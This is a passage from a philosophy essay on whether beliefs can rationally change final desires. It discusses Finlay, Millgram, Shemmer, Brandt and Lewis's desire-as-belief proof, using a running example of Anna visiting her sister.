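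Rationalists argue that a Humean is not entitled to call Anna irrational. Hume criticised desires only for resting on false beliefs, but Anna's beliefs are true and she draws all the right conclusions from them. A Humean can say that people who want an end normally want the means, but this makes Anna unusual, like a double-jointed person, rather than irrational. Korsgaard pointed out, in a passage Finlay quotes, that we can imagine a being who works out the means to its ends correctly and isn't moved by what it finds, or even one drawn to whatever would frustrate its ends. If wanting the means to our ends is only a fact about how human minds happen to work, it is hard to see why our way of working is the rational one.

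Some Humeans have answered that a reason is just a desire paired with a belief, so anyone moved by such a pair acts for a reason. Finlay thinks this confuses two kinds of reason. Metal fatigue may be the reason why a plane crashed, but it isn't a reason for the plane to crash. Likewise, a desire and a belief may explain why Anna went to the station without showing that she should have gone.

Supposing that people have an extra desire to take the means to their ends doesn't help, though natural selection might well have given them one. Catching the train would also be a means to satisfying that desire, and Anna could be just as unmoved by this.

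A Humean could instead add a norm, and Smith suggests one modelled on logic. Someone who believes p, and that if p then q, ought to believe q. Similarly, someone who wants an end and believes she can achieve it in a certain way ought to want to act in that way. Smith admits that the norm needs qualifying, since he isn't irrational for failing to want to kill his wife for the insurance money. But he thinks opponents of rationalism can accept it, because it concerns only what people should want given what they already want. In his contribution to *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt, 2004), he describes instrumental rationality as coherence between a person's non-instrumental desires and her means-end beliefs.

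This allows a Humean to say what is wrong with Anna, but the norm needs defending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would apply to her whether or not she wanted to comply with it. Someone who became a Humean because he doubted that there were any objective norms would have to explain why he accepts this one. Korsgaard (2008) complains in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that most philosophers take the norm for granted. She argues that unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends, we are not required to take the means to any.

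Her view has some appeal because of the problem philosophers call "bootstrapping". If adopting an end always gave people a reason to take the means, they could create reasons for doing pointless things merely by adopting pointless ends. One reply, the "wide-scope" reading described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doesn't require any judgement about which ends are worth having. On this reading, the requirement forbids only the combination of having an end and being unwilling to take the necessary means. Anna can satisfy it by becoming willing to take the train or by giving up on seeing her sister. If she does neither, she seems incoherent, though philosophers dispute why anyone should care about being coherent.

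### Finlay's reply to the rationalists

Finlay thinks that the unmoved Anna is impossible. His argument starts from a view of desire that he believes Nagel and Korsgaard share.

1. To want something is, at least in part, to have motivation towards it.
2. Motivation is always towards some activity, but many of the things people want are not activities of theirs. A father may want his children to be happy, which isn't something he can do.
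3. So motivation towards an end must be motivation towards making it so.
4. To believe that an action is a means to an end is to believe that it is part of making the end so.
5. So to want an end is already to have motivation towards what one believes to be the means.

Donald Davidson had offered a simpler explanation, but it covers only some cases. A man who flips a switch turns on the light by that very action, so his desire to turn on the light explains the flipping directly. Finlay points out that this won't work where the end isn't an action, or where the means only causes it. For Anna, catching the 6.40 isn't the same thing as seeing her sister, but Finlay's own argument doesn't require it to be. If someone at the ticket machine asked her what she was doing, she would probably say that she was going to see her sister, and under that description it is clear why her desire moves her to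 buy a ticket. Her belief has given the desire a direction, and she needs no separate desire to catch the train. Finlay finds a precedent in Hume, who wrote that greed changes its own direction when a person sees that restraint would satisfy it better.

Finlay thinks the motivation in a desire may consist entirely of mental activity. He imagines Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife but never acts on it. If Jason were offered a job abroad, he might still feel for a moment that being separated from her counts against it, and this weighing is itself a way of protecting his prospects with her. If Anna looks for other routes to her sister's town, or hesitates over plans that would make a visit harder, she wants to see her sister and has some motivation towards the means. If she does nothing of the kind, even in thought, then according to Finlay she doesn't actively want to see her sister,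 even if she says she does.

The argument works well against anyone who accepts its first step, but someone who thinks that desire is essentially a disposition to feel pleasure will not. They could describe an Anna who feels pleasure at the thought of her sister but never acts. Finlay rejects such theories, but he relies mainly on his readers sharing his intuitions about them.

If the argument is right, wanting the end guarantees motivation towards the means, so nobody can be irrational for lacking that motivation. This is a problem for the idea of an instrumental norm because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, an "ought" that nobody could flout isn't really an "ought". Finlay accepts this consequence, and in *Against All Reason?* (2009) he is sceptical that there is an instrumental norm at all. In *Motivation to the Means* he adds that any such norm would have to apply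 to intentions. A man may want a soda but reasonably refuse to spend the commemorative coins that the machine would take. If he firmly intended to buy the soda, knew that he had to use the coins and still kept them in his pocket, he would seem irrational. An argument about what it is to want something does not by itself show that such a man couldn't exist.

### The combination reply

Anna wants to see her sister, and reading the timetable on Friday night doesn't change what would satisfy that desire. If a friend drives her there on Saturday, she gets what she wanted even though she misses the train. Her belief changed what she did by combining with her desire, without changing the content of that desire.

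This is the combination reply, and every account of the new desire is consistent with it. Anna's wish to see her sister may have become part of a larger state, caused a second desire, contributed to a reason or taken a new direction, but it did not become a wish for something else in any of these cases. Ordinary means-end reasoning therefore supports the weak thesis at most. On Finlay's account it doesn't quite support even that, because the weak thesis requires beliefs to produce desires for means, and he thinks Anna doesn't need such a desire.

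The wide-scope requirement gives a defender of the middle thesis no clear example of a belief cancelling a desire. Suppose that the only train left at 3.15 and cost £300. If Anna responded by giving up the visit, she would be giving up a plan, but she would still like to see her sister and would accept a lift at once. Finlay makes the same point about the man with the coins, whose desire may survive as a readiness to notice some other way of getting a drink. The middle thesis concerns desires that rest on a false presupposition, and a high fare doesn't show that Anna's desire rests on one.

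A better answer for the defender is to grant that the old desire stays the same and ask what else has to change for the combination to work. Anna reads the timetable at noon on Friday and boards the train nearly nineteen hours later. In the meantime she buys a ticket, turns down a late dinner and sets her alarm, all to catch the 6.40. She may not be thinking about her sister while she does some of these things. Some state of hers has to represent catching that train and keep guiding her towards it. Whether it is a desire or an intention, this state is a goal representation by the definition used here, and she didn't have it before she read the timetable.

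The new goal has to be impressible. If the railway moves the departure to 6.25, Anna must aim for 6.25, and if it cancels the train, she must stop aiming for it. The goal also has to be expressive enough to pick out one train on one day, since a goal of leaving early might bring her to the platform at 6.45. A creature with Anna's wish and all of her beliefs, but whose only possible goals were to move towards her sister and to stay where it was, would know the timetable and still set off on foot. Like the side module of the blue-minimizing robot, it would have the right information but no way to act on it.

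Smith or Finlay could say that Anna doesn't need to store a new goal. Whenever she has to decide something, she could consult her wish and her belief afresh and work out that she should go to bed early. Her beliefs would hold all the detail about trains, and her wish would only need to be able to combine with whatever she came to believe about ways of reaching her sister. Impressibility and expressiveness would then belong to the wish and the belief together, and no separate goal would have changed. This is possible, but it would be a laborious way to live. It also fits badly with the hour Anna spent preparing for a train she no longer had any reason to catch, since consulting her beliefs would have reminded her of Spain.

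The answer therefore supports only a slightly reworded weak thesis, that a rational agent's beliefs must be able to direct it towards new goals that serve the goals it already has. A woman whose wish to see her sister could never change, whatever she learned, might be just as good as Anna at catching trains. To show that she was less rational than Anna, we would have to find something she could learn that ought to change the wish itself, perhaps that the visits made both sisters miserable.

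## Desiring at will

Suppose Anna learns that her visits make her and her sister miserable, and she goes on wanting to visit. According to instrumentalism, she may be rational. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defines this as the view that people can choose the means to their ends more or less rationally, but that the ends themselves are neither rational nor irrational. The news gives Anna a reason to stay at home only if she wants something that the visits spoil, such as her sister's happiness. If all she wants is to see her sister, she can ignore the news without making a mistake.

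Elijah Millgram attacks this view in his book *Practical Induction* (1997). He starts from the fact that people can't acquire a desire just by deciding to have it. Anna can decide to catch a train, but she can't decide to want a stamp collection for its own sake. In the abstract of "Deciding to Desire" (in Fehige and Wessels, *Preferences*, 1998), Millgram claims that this inability is not an accident of human psychology, and that explaining it shows a widely held view of practical reasoning to be false.

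### Millgram's argument

Beliefs are a useful comparison. Anna would like there to be a later train. If she could simply decide to believe there was one, that belief would give her no reason to go back to sleep, because it wouldn't be based on any facts about trains. Her actual belief about the 6.40 can guide her because it depends on the timetable, and she has to give it up if the timetable turns out to be last year's. Millgram calls this dependence a "backward-directed" commitment (quoted in Buckareff's review, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*), and he thinks desires must have such commitments too. He argues roughly as follows.

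1. A desire is partly a basis for inference. Other things being equal, someone who wants a thing can conclude that she has a reason to get it.
2. A state can be a basis for inference only if it depends for its own justification on something else, as a belief depends on evidence.
3. A state that a person could adopt at will would not depend on anything else in this way, because she could have it whatever the facts were.
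4. So a state that she could adopt at will would not be a desire.
5. If instrumentalism were true, final desires would give reasons simply by being desires, and people could rationally adopt them at will.
6. So instrumentalism is false.

People may be unable to desire at will only because their brains lack the machinery for it. Millgram therefore imagines a pill that supplies it. In *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, Shemmer (2005) describes the pill as changing what a person desires without changing any facts about what is desirable.

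Suppose Dan has always found bottle tops dull. He takes a pill to make him want to collect them for their own sake, but it doesn't make them prettier or more fun to hunt for. The next morning he notices an urge to search the bins in the park. He remembers that he has this urge only because he chose to have it, and that he could just as easily have chosen to want teaspoons. Millgram expects someone in this position to think it would be crazy to act on the urge. But if Dan draws no conclusion from the urge about what to do, by step 1 it isn't a desire. A better pill would fail for the same reason.

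Dan is in much the same position as Quinn's radio man, but Millgram's diagnosis differs from that of Smithies and Weiss, who thought the radio man lacked a feeling of attraction. Millgram thinks Dan has nothing for his urge to answer to, so a feeling of attraction that came from the same pill would presumably not help.

Some philosophers think people keep their desires in order through second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. According to Buckareff, Millgram replies that such desires can't explain why our desires are as manageable as they are. If people can't desire at will, wanting to have a desire doesn't produce it.

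Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't quite establish the strong thesis. It implies that final desires must respond to something, but not necessarily to beliefs. On Millgram's view, desires depend on feelings of pleasure, which depend on what is really desirable. An animal that learned how good a food was by tasting it might meet his requirement while having few beliefs.

### Shemmer's reply

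Yonatan Shemmer accepts the connection that Millgram draws in step 5 between instrumentalism and desiring at will. But he thinks desiring at will is possible, so he does not see the connection as a problem for instrumentalism.

Sydney Shoemaker had already made a simpler objection. He argued that if Anna could change her taste for broccoli at will, she could also change her desire to eat it, so the obstacle to desiring at will is merely empirical. Shemmer thinks this concedes Millgram's main point. Anna's new desire would be rational only because broccoli now tasted good to her, so something other than a desire would support it. Broccoli is also a poor example because people usually want it partly as a means to a pleasant taste, while an instrumentalist has to defend at-will changes to desires that don't depend on anything further.

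Shemmer replies that we can't tell whether Dan has a reason to search the bins until we know what the pill did to him. If it gave him a real desire, he has a reason, however odd it looks. If it gave him something less, he is right to ignore it, but this shows only that the pill didn't work. Even if no pill could create a real desire, people might be able to create one in some other way.

Fehige suggests a different way to deal with drugs. He thinks that to desire something is, roughly, to find the thought of it pleasant when one imagines it fully and vividly. A drug that made someone enthusiastic about bottle tops would be a problem for this definition, and one of his remedies is to ask how she would feel in a cool hour, when she was sober. An instrumentalist who accepts this remedy can agree with Millgram that Dan has no reason to search the bins. But the remedy works only if the drug wears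 off. If its effects were permanent, Dan would be just as enthusiastic in his cool hours.

Shemmer also mentions people who want expensive gadgets. If they have the money, they find it rational to buy the gadgets, even though they would consider them unworthy of desire if they didn't happen to desire them. The example is less clear than he needs, because people who buy gadgets usually expect to enjoy them, and Millgram could say that their desire depends on this expected pleasure.

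If people can desire at will, it is puzzling that they don't do it all the time. Shemmer explains that desiring at will is another kind of action, and a rational person does it only when her existing desires and plans favour it. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* gives an example, adapted from Richard Arneson, of someone whose desires don't favour it. A person who is married to Sam and devoted to family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking is offered a pill that will remove all these desires and leave only a desire to know more about the world. Everything this person cares about gives them a reason to refuse the pill.

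But Shemmer's explanation covers only desires that people have reason not to acquire. A man whose doctor has told him to exercise would have an easier life if he wanted to run for its own sake, and all his other desires favour wanting it. He can buy shoes, go out with a friend and hope that the desire comes, but he can't produce it on the spot as he can raise his arm. Shemmer could say that the man's power over his desires is weak, like most people's power to move their ears. The obstacle would then be empirical, which is all Shemmer needs to answer Millgram, but this leaves little evidence that anyone can desire at will.

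An earlier paper, Shemmer (2004), *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason*, tries to supply an argument that people can desire at will. It starts from a dilemma that Hume described. A farmer whose corn is ripe today needs his neighbour's help, and the neighbour will need his help tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but once the first farmer has his harvest in, he will have no reason to return the help. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their corn. Shemmer argues that Humeans face this dilemma only if they assume that people can't directly control their desires. Presumably the first farmer could otherwise decide today to want to return the help, and his neighbour could rely on this. The case shows that desiring at will would be very useful, but it is weaker evidence that people can do it, because farmers who return help may be moved by gratitude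 or concern for their reputations.

Shemmer has a good answer to Millgram's claim that desiring at will is impossible in principle. Instrumentalists and their opponents disagree about whether an unsupported desire can give someone a reason, so the feeling that Dan would be crazy to search the bins can't settle the matter. But Millgram is still right about the more modest point that nothing Dan knows about bottle tops supports his new interest in them. Even if someone had paid him £1,000 to take the pill, the money would have been a reason to have the desire, but it wouldn't have made bottle tops any more worth having.

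Shemmer's position also bears on the strong thesis, because it would let even an instrumentalist accept that beliefs can revise final desires, provided that some other desire always plays a part in the revision. Instrumentalists have long allowed that people can discover new means, or find out that they were mistaken about their goals. Shemmer thinks that desiring at will would make instrumentalism "truly dynamic", since people could also rationally change their basic goals. The farmer believes that wanting to return the help will save his corn, so he comes to want to return it for its own sake. His belief combines with an old desire to produce a new final desire.

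### Learning what matters from experience

Millgram's alternative to instrumentalism doesn't depend on the argument about pills. He thinks that people learn what is worth wanting from experience, much as they learn what the world is like. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram (1993) gives the example of an acquaintance, Michelle, whose company looked after plants in offices. She found a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves and, because replacing it would have been expensive, revived it with pruning, careful watering and rooting hormone. This thrilled her, and she concluded that she liked bringing living things back to health through her own skill and perseverance, and that her next job should involve this.

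Michelle began with a desire to save her company money and ended with a desire to care for living things. Millgram calls this kind of reasoning practical induction. It moves from judgements that particular things were worth doing to a general judgement about what is worth doing. In Buckareff's example, a man who has found many pints of Guinness worth drinking concludes that Guinness is worth drinking.

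Millgram treats pleasure as the evidence. By pleasure he means a feeling that what one is doing is going well and deserves one's energy, which a person can have without noticing it. He doesn't mean a sensation, since skiing, reading poetry and dozing in the sun have no sensation in common. When he opens the refrigerator and sees milk, he believes there is milk there without inferring it from other beliefs. He thinks pleasure is a similar judgement about what is desirable. It can be wrong, as a drug addict's is, but eyesight can be wrong too, as when a conjuror fools an audience.

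Displeasure is evidence too. Pat, a dancer in New York, supported herself by waiting tables. She began each new job with enthusiasm, came to hate it, fought with the boss and got fired, each time sooner than before. She cried constantly and couldn't manage her errands, but it took her a long time to see what was making her miserable. In the end she quit on the first day of a job, before taking an order. According to Millgram, she took her despair as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing and wasn't trying to avoid displeasure.

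A Humean will say that Michelle and Pat wanted pleasant lives all along and learned how to get them, just as Ruth may have wanted enjoyment rather than a warm house. Millgram replies by comparing pleasure to conviction. Successful inquiry leaves people convinced of more things, but conviction isn't their aim. Someone who wanted only conviction could spend his time with the well-groomed, sincere-sounding young men who always persuade him, but they would stop persuading him once he realised what he was doing. Similarly, Millgram thinks, people soon stop enjoying a pleasure that they believe has nothing to do with whether its object is worth having. Michelle, however, still takes pleasure in the tree after thinking about it.

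The analogy is helpful, though pleasures seem to survive contrary beliefs more easily than convictions do. Many people enjoy a silly song while believing it has no merit. Millgram could say that they find the experience of hearing it desirable, but then it is hard to think of a pleasure that would count as mistaken.

Buckareff raises a related objection, based on Gilbert Harman's rule that we shouldn't credit practical reasoning with a conclusion that theoretical reasoning can reach by itself. The Guinness drinker may only be predicting that he will enjoy another pint. If he suddenly feels like a beer of that sort, the prediction combines with this desire without changing it. Millgram answers that when people enter a new area of life, they have no desire that matches what they learn there. Buckareff isn't certain that this answer is enough.

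An instrumentalist can always suppose that there was a more general desire. In Millgram's example, a man wants a blender, thinks it over and decides that he wants a food processor. An instrumentalist may say that the man really wanted a glitzy kitchen appliance. If the man then decides on expensive spices, perhaps he wanted excitement in the kitchen. Pressed far enough, the instrumentalist will say that the man wanted happiness. But Millgram calls happiness a "dummy goal", because nobody can pursue it without first working out what it would consist in, which is itself reasoning about ends. This objection is strong against appeals to happiness but weaker against appeals to less general desires, and Michelle could well have had a long-standing wish for absorbing work. We would have to know more about her earlier life to decide.

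In a later interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram argues that instrumentalism would suit a migrating bird. Winter comes at the same time every year, so the bird can start wanting to fly south as winter approaches. Human occupations appear and disappear too quickly for natural selection to have given people the right goals, so they have to learn what matters as they go. This gives the strong thesis some support, but only for agents whose circumstances change in ways their existing goals don't fit. A person whose life was as predictable as the bird's might reason well throughout it without revising a final desire.

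Millgram once drew a more radical conclusion in his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, where he claimed that belief-desire psychology expresses instrumentalism and "stands or falls" with it. He based his argument on G. E. Moore's paradox that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", even though both parts could be true. The absurdity suggests that having a belief involves commitments, so that a theory of what beliefs are can't be separated from a theory of what justifies what. Millgram concluded that belief-desire psychology can't be even a rudimentary empirical theory.

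Even if that conclusion is right, "stands or falls" seems too strong. Once Michelle has learned to love reviving plants, we can explain why she looks for a job in a nursery by what she now wants and what she believes about nurseries. If Millgram is right about how she came to want it, belief-desire psychology is incomplete, because it doesn't describe how experience supports new desires. But it can still correctly explain how she acts on them.

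### Making a vague end more exact

David Wiggins describes a less dramatic way to reason about ends. In "Deliberation and Practical Reason", an essay on Aristotle, he argues that people often start with a vaguely described end and deliberate about what would count as achieving it. If Anna wants an entertaining evening, she may have to decide what would count as one before she can ask how to have it. Ruth did something similar when she decided that a warm house needed still air as well as a certain temperature.

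Some philosophers who accept this description doubt that the activity is reasoning. Aurel Kolnai, whom Millgram quotes, calls it "shot through with arbitrariness". Sarah Broadie argues that a vague end can't entail a precise one, because the precise end has more content. Neither logic nor added facts about the world would help. A premise stating what the end really consists in would help, but we would then have to ask where it came from. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (2012) considers the similar worry that people may deliberate about their ends and modify them without this being rational.

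Millgram thinks experience can supply Broadie's missing premise. In his example, he is wondering whether a performance by Mummenschanz, a mime troupe, would be entertaining. A friend tells him that they mime inanimate objects, which doesn't answer the question. He can find out by going, or he can rely on a friend who went and found it vastly entertaining.

This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, because it shows that someone can be wrong about what would satisfy a vague end. But it is open to the combination reply. Millgram may only have discovered that Mummenschanz entertains him, with his wish to be entertained unchanged. A change of content would be clearer in a woman who had always assumed that an entertaining evening is one when she laughs a lot. Suppose she watches the mimes in fascinated silence, and afterwards an evening of good jokes is no longer what she wants. Her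 experience has changed which evenings would satisfy her and given her a reason for the change.

Wiggins's kind of deliberation therefore supports the middle thesis. It can't replace practical induction, because it needs a vaguer end to start from, and as far as we know Michelle had no vague wish to look after living things. It also can't show that someone should give up an end altogether. Anna could use it to decide that seeing her sister means taking walks with her rather than sitting through long lunches, but if every kind of visit made them both miserable, it couldn't help her any further.

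### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt asks whether a desire would survive logic and vivid attention to the relevant facts, and a person can lose an end altogether under this test. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, writes that Brandt distinguishes what is objectively rational, given all the relevant information available, from what is subjectively rational, given the beliefs that the person's evidence supports at the time. Brandt calls the process of facing the facts cognitive psychotherapy and describes it as "value-free reflection", so the therapist doesn't tell the person what is worth wanting.

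Brandt thought such reflection could change final desires because of how people acquire them. In the abstract of his essay in *Preferences*, he writes that people come to want a kind of event more if it has accompanied pleasant events in the past. But a person's past experience may be misleading. Someone bitten by a vicious dog as a child may want to avoid all dogs, and thinking about how gentle most dogs are might remove that desire. Brandt lists seven defects that reflection can expose, including picturing the facts inadequately, overlooking unpleasant ones, relying on false beliefs and generalising from abnormal cases. A preference may also come from a temporary state such as hunger, a failure to tell different things apart or a teacher's suggestions.

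Brandt can offer a rival explanation of Michelle's case: perhaps her pleasure in the tree simply caused her to want more work of the same kind, and was not evidence of anything. He placed his account of motivation in the Humean tradition, and this explanation would let a Humean accept that she acquired a new final desire without concluding that she had discovered a reason for having it.

The test is hard to carry out. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's book, Brandt admitted that people can't keep every feature of their options equally vivid at once, and so always fall short of ideal rationality. A more basic problem is that a desire can survive learning the facts without being supported by them. Shemmer gives the example of someone who wants to go to the beach without knowing the weather. If she would still want to go after learning that it was sunny, her desire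 passes Brandt's test. But the sunshine alone doesn't give her a reason to go. She might know that it was a beautiful day, want to stay at home drinking guava juice, and have no reason to go to the beach.

### Causing and supporting a change of desire

Hubin describes a person who loses his taste for tripe once he vividly appreciates where it comes from. This is a problem for Brandt because the facts remove the desire without showing that anything is wrong with tripe. Taking in information can cause a desire to change, but the information supports the change only if it counts for or against wanting the thing. To respond rationally, the person must also change his desire because the information counts that way.

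Some of the defects Brandt describes concern support and others may not. Suppose that Maya wants to be a barrister for its own sake. If she learns that she had a false picture of the work and that most of it is reading contracts, this counts against wanting the job. If she learns that she wants it because a teacher she admired once suggested it, the desire may disappear just as quickly. But the origin of her desire has no bearing on what the law is like. She probably also learned from a teacher that the earth is round, and that is no reason to doubt it. At most she has lost a reason to trust the desire, if she had assumed it came from knowing something about the work.

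Piper challenges Brandt to explain how his therapy is supposed to work. If desires are settled dispositions that people acquire by habit, encountering facts and logic can't create one. If it does create one, Piper thinks this must be because the person recognises that the desire is rational. Nagel and other Kantians believe this, but Brandt meant to offer a Humean alternative. The dilemma overlooks the possibility that going over the facts again and again could itself form a habit. Someone might lose her fear of dogs this way without ever judging that it was unreasonable. But this would explain only how the facts cause the change, and Brandt would still need to explain how they support it.

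He can't easily give one, because his reflection is value-free by design. We need some view of what makes things worth wanting before we can say that the contracts count against being a barrister but the slaughterhouse doesn't count against tripe. Millgram has such a view, since he treats pleasure as evidence of what is desirable. Another possibility is that desires are beliefs about what is good, or at least depend on such beliefs. A Humean can use the distinction only to say that information supports dropping a desire for a means that won't work or for a golden kingdom that doesn't exist. This establishes at most the middle thesis, because the strong thesis needs discoveries that count against a final desire whose object is attainable.

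What Anna learns about her visits might change whether she wants to make them. Suppose her sister writes that she is wretched for days after each one. Anna remembers her own gloomy Sundays and gradually stops wanting to go. If her sister later wrote that a new medicine had caused her low spirits, and Anna's Sundays also improved, Anna would want to visit again.

Suppose instead that Anna once had a landlord who sent her threatening letters in green ink. When she notices that her sister has started to write in green, her wish to see her disappears, and it would have disappeared even if the letter had described their last visit as the happiest day of the year. If her sister switched to blue, the wish would return. This goal is at least as impressible as the one in the first story, since Anna's beliefs reliably remove and restore it, and her beliefs about the ink are true. But the colour of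 the ink is no reason to want to see her sister or not to. If all Anna's desires changed in this way, she would be less rational than a woman who kept wanting to see her sister whatever she learned.

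## Lewis's theorem on desires and beliefs about the good

If a rational person wanted each thing exactly as much as she believed it to be good, she could not react to the green ink as Anna does. The philosopher David Lewis used decision theory to argue that nobody who learns from evidence in the standard way could have desires that match their beliefs about the good in this way.

### How beliefs affect expected value

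Decision theory represents a person's beliefs by probabilities and her desires by numbers called desirabilities. Suppose Anna values a train trip to her sister's at 10 if the train is on time and at 2 if it is late. If she thinks the two equally likely, the trip is worth 6 to her. Then she reads that nine in ten trains on the line run on time. The trip is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 to her.

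Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, give the general rule, which comes from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. To find the desirability of a claim A, we divide the ways A could be true into separate cases, multiply each case's desirability by its probability given A, and add the results.

What Anna read made her much keener on the trip but didn't change how much she valued arriving on time or arriving late. Those two values may be averages over further cases, such as her sister being in a good or a bad mood. On the standard picture, as Bradley and List (2009) explain in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, the averaging stops at possibilities so complete that they leave nothing to be uncertain about, and a person's desires for these don't depend on her beliefs. Anna's case illustrates the combination reply with numbers, since the information changes how strongly she wants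 the trip by combining with values that stay the same.

### The desire-as-belief thesis

Lewis used this framework in two papers, "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996), to test a view he opposed. Some of Hume's critics think that nobody can believe that something would be good without wanting it. Lewis turned this into an equation, the desire-as-belief thesis:

Des(A) = P(A is good)

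Des(A) is how desirable a person finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(A is good) is the probability that person gives to A being good. If Anna is 70 per cent sure that it would be good for her sister to live nearer, she should want this with a strength of 0.7. The equation has to hold for every A, and it has to keep holding as her beliefs change.

If the equation were true of rational people, the strong thesis would follow almost immediately. For example, Anna's desire to see her sister for its own sake would weaken whenever she became less sure that seeing her was good.

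Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that the equation matters to Humeans too. The equation concerns only how a rational person's beliefs and desires should be related, and Michael Smith, a Humean, allows that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to go together. "Good" could also mean just "likely to satisfy my desires". A proof against the equation would then show that a rational person can't always want things to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her, which would be awkward for almost everyone.

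### Lewis's proof

Lewis came to think that his first proof, from 1988, was needlessly complicated. His 1996 proof adds only two assumptions to the thesis. The first is that people should learn by conditionalising, which means that when a person learns something, her new probability for any other claim should be her old probability for that claim given what she has learned. The second, called Invariance, is that learning that A is true doesn't change Des(A).

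1. By the thesis, Des(A) equals the probability that A is good.
2. The thesis must still hold after the person learns that A is true. Des(A) will then equal the probability that A is good given A.
3. By Invariance, Des(A) is the same before and after she learns that A is true.
4. So the probability that A is good equals the probability that A is good given A. In other words, "A" and "A is good" are independent.
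5. This must be so at all times, whatever else she has learned. But ordinary learning can make the two claims depend on each other.

Suppose that a firm in Anna's town has offered her sister a job, and let A be the claim that her sister accepted it. Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that her sister accepted and a 50% chance that accepting was good, and she treats the two as independent. A friend who knows the facts then tells Anna that if her sister turned the job down, that was a mistake. Anna learns that her sister accepted, or that accepting would have been good, or both, which rules out only the last row of the table.

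| Possibility | Before the remark | After it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepted, and accepting was good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She accepted, and accepting wasn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She declined, and accepting would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She declined, and accepting wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Accepting is good in two of the three remaining rows, so by the thesis Des(A) is now 2/3. Suppose Anna then learned that her sister had accepted. Only the first two rows would be left, and accepting is good in one of them, so by the thesis Des(A) would fall to 1/2. This drop makes sense, because the friend's remark was about what follows if her sister declined. But according to Invariance, learning A can't change Des(A), so Des(A) must have been 1/2 before Anna learned A, which contradicts the earlier value of 2/3.

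The friend might instead have said that her sister made a mistake if she accepted. The thesis alone would then give 1/3, and with Invariance it would give 0. Hájek and Pettit point out that such gaps can be large, so it doesn't help to weaken the thesis by requiring only that desirability be close or proportional to the probability of being good. The thesis holds only in trivial cases, such as when the person is already certain whether A is true.

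Lewis thought he could not give up the standard theory of rational belief, so he gave up the thesis. The philosopher Graham Oddie thought the 1988 proof was unsound, but said if it were sound, it would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value.

### A shifting meaning for "good"

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but think his opponents can avoid its conclusion. They suggest that "good" may be indexical, like "here", which refers to different places depending on where the speaker is. The proof assumes that "accepting was good" has the same meaning throughout. If its meaning changes with Anna's state of mind, the 2/3 and the 1/2 may be probabilities of two different claims, in which case they don't conflict.

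Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. If Anna's desire for A has a strength of 0.6, she probably gives some claim a probability of 0.6, perhaps that it will rain on Tuesday, and we could always relabel that claim "A is good". But relabeling it would not make it a claim about what is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that established theories of ethics explain how the meaning of "A is good" changes, so the match between desire and belief need not be arbitrary. According to what G. E. Moore called subjectivism, a person who calls something good is reporting that she approves of it. Some consequentialists think that the right action for a person is the one with the best expected results by her own probability estimates, so what "right" means for her depends on those estimates.

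Subjectivism faces an old objection. If it is true, then when Anna says the job is good and her mother says it isn't, each is reporting only her own attitude, so they don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that if the two women assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitude is a sign that one of them has gone wrong, and they have something to discuss.

Even if this reply works, subjectivism is of little use to a defender of transformability. If Anna's belief that something is good is a belief that she approves of it, her belief matches her desire because it reports that desire, whereas transformability requires beliefs to change desires. The consequentialist theory does better, because Anna's beliefs about what will happen help to determine which action she wants to take. But these beliefs combine with a standard of good results, and the theory doesn't explain how she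 could revise that standard.

### Does Invariance fit decision theory?

Stefánsson and Bradley reject the proof itself. They argue that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. On the usual interpretation of that theory, the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be, given what the person already expects.

Suppose Anna is on a train that she thinks is equally likely to arrive on time or late. Her prospects are worth 6, and the news that it will be on time would raise them to 10, a gain of 4. If she were already 90 per cent sure, her prospects would be worth 9.2 and the same news would add only 0.8. If she were certain, it would add nothing. On this interpretation, learning that A is true usually changes the desirability of A, contrary to Invariance. Jeffrey accepted that nobody can desire what they already believe to be true, and Stefánsson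 and Bradley find a similar idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire what they do not yet have.

We get the same result if we measure a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it. Anna might pay £5 to make her train arrive on time, but she wouldn't pay anything once it had.

According to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, however, Jeffrey himself and James Joyce, in their influential books on decision theory, both accept a thesis that implies Invariance, so it is not simply a slip on Lewis's part. Anna's case seems to involve two quantities: the value of arriving on time, which was 10 throughout, and the gap between that value and what she expected, which shrank. Stefánsson and Bradley agree that her ranking of the possible outcomes need not change. Someone who thinks desirability should measure the first quantity can keep Invariance, but must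 then find another answer to Lewis.

Bradley and List separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good, and show that the thesis and Invariance can both hold if a person treats the two kinds as independent and learns only facts about what happens. The friend's remark instead connected what Anna's sister did with what would have been good for her to do. Once Anna has heard it, whether her sister accepted is evidence about whether accepting was good. It is then unsurprising if learning whether her sister accepted changes how much Anna wants her to have accepted, so Bradley and List see no reason to insist on Invariance in such cases.

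Lewis's reason was that a complete description of a possibility would include what was good in it, so nobody would need to consult her own opinions to value it. For example, he said that if pain were the only good and everyone was about to suffer horribly for ever, that would be good, although he didn't think pain was good. Stefánsson and Bradley object that his argument requires every complete possibility to include a claim about its own goodness. Anna can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting any claim that refers to itself in this way.

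I find that the friend's remark shows how much depends on this dispute, since advice often mixes facts with values.

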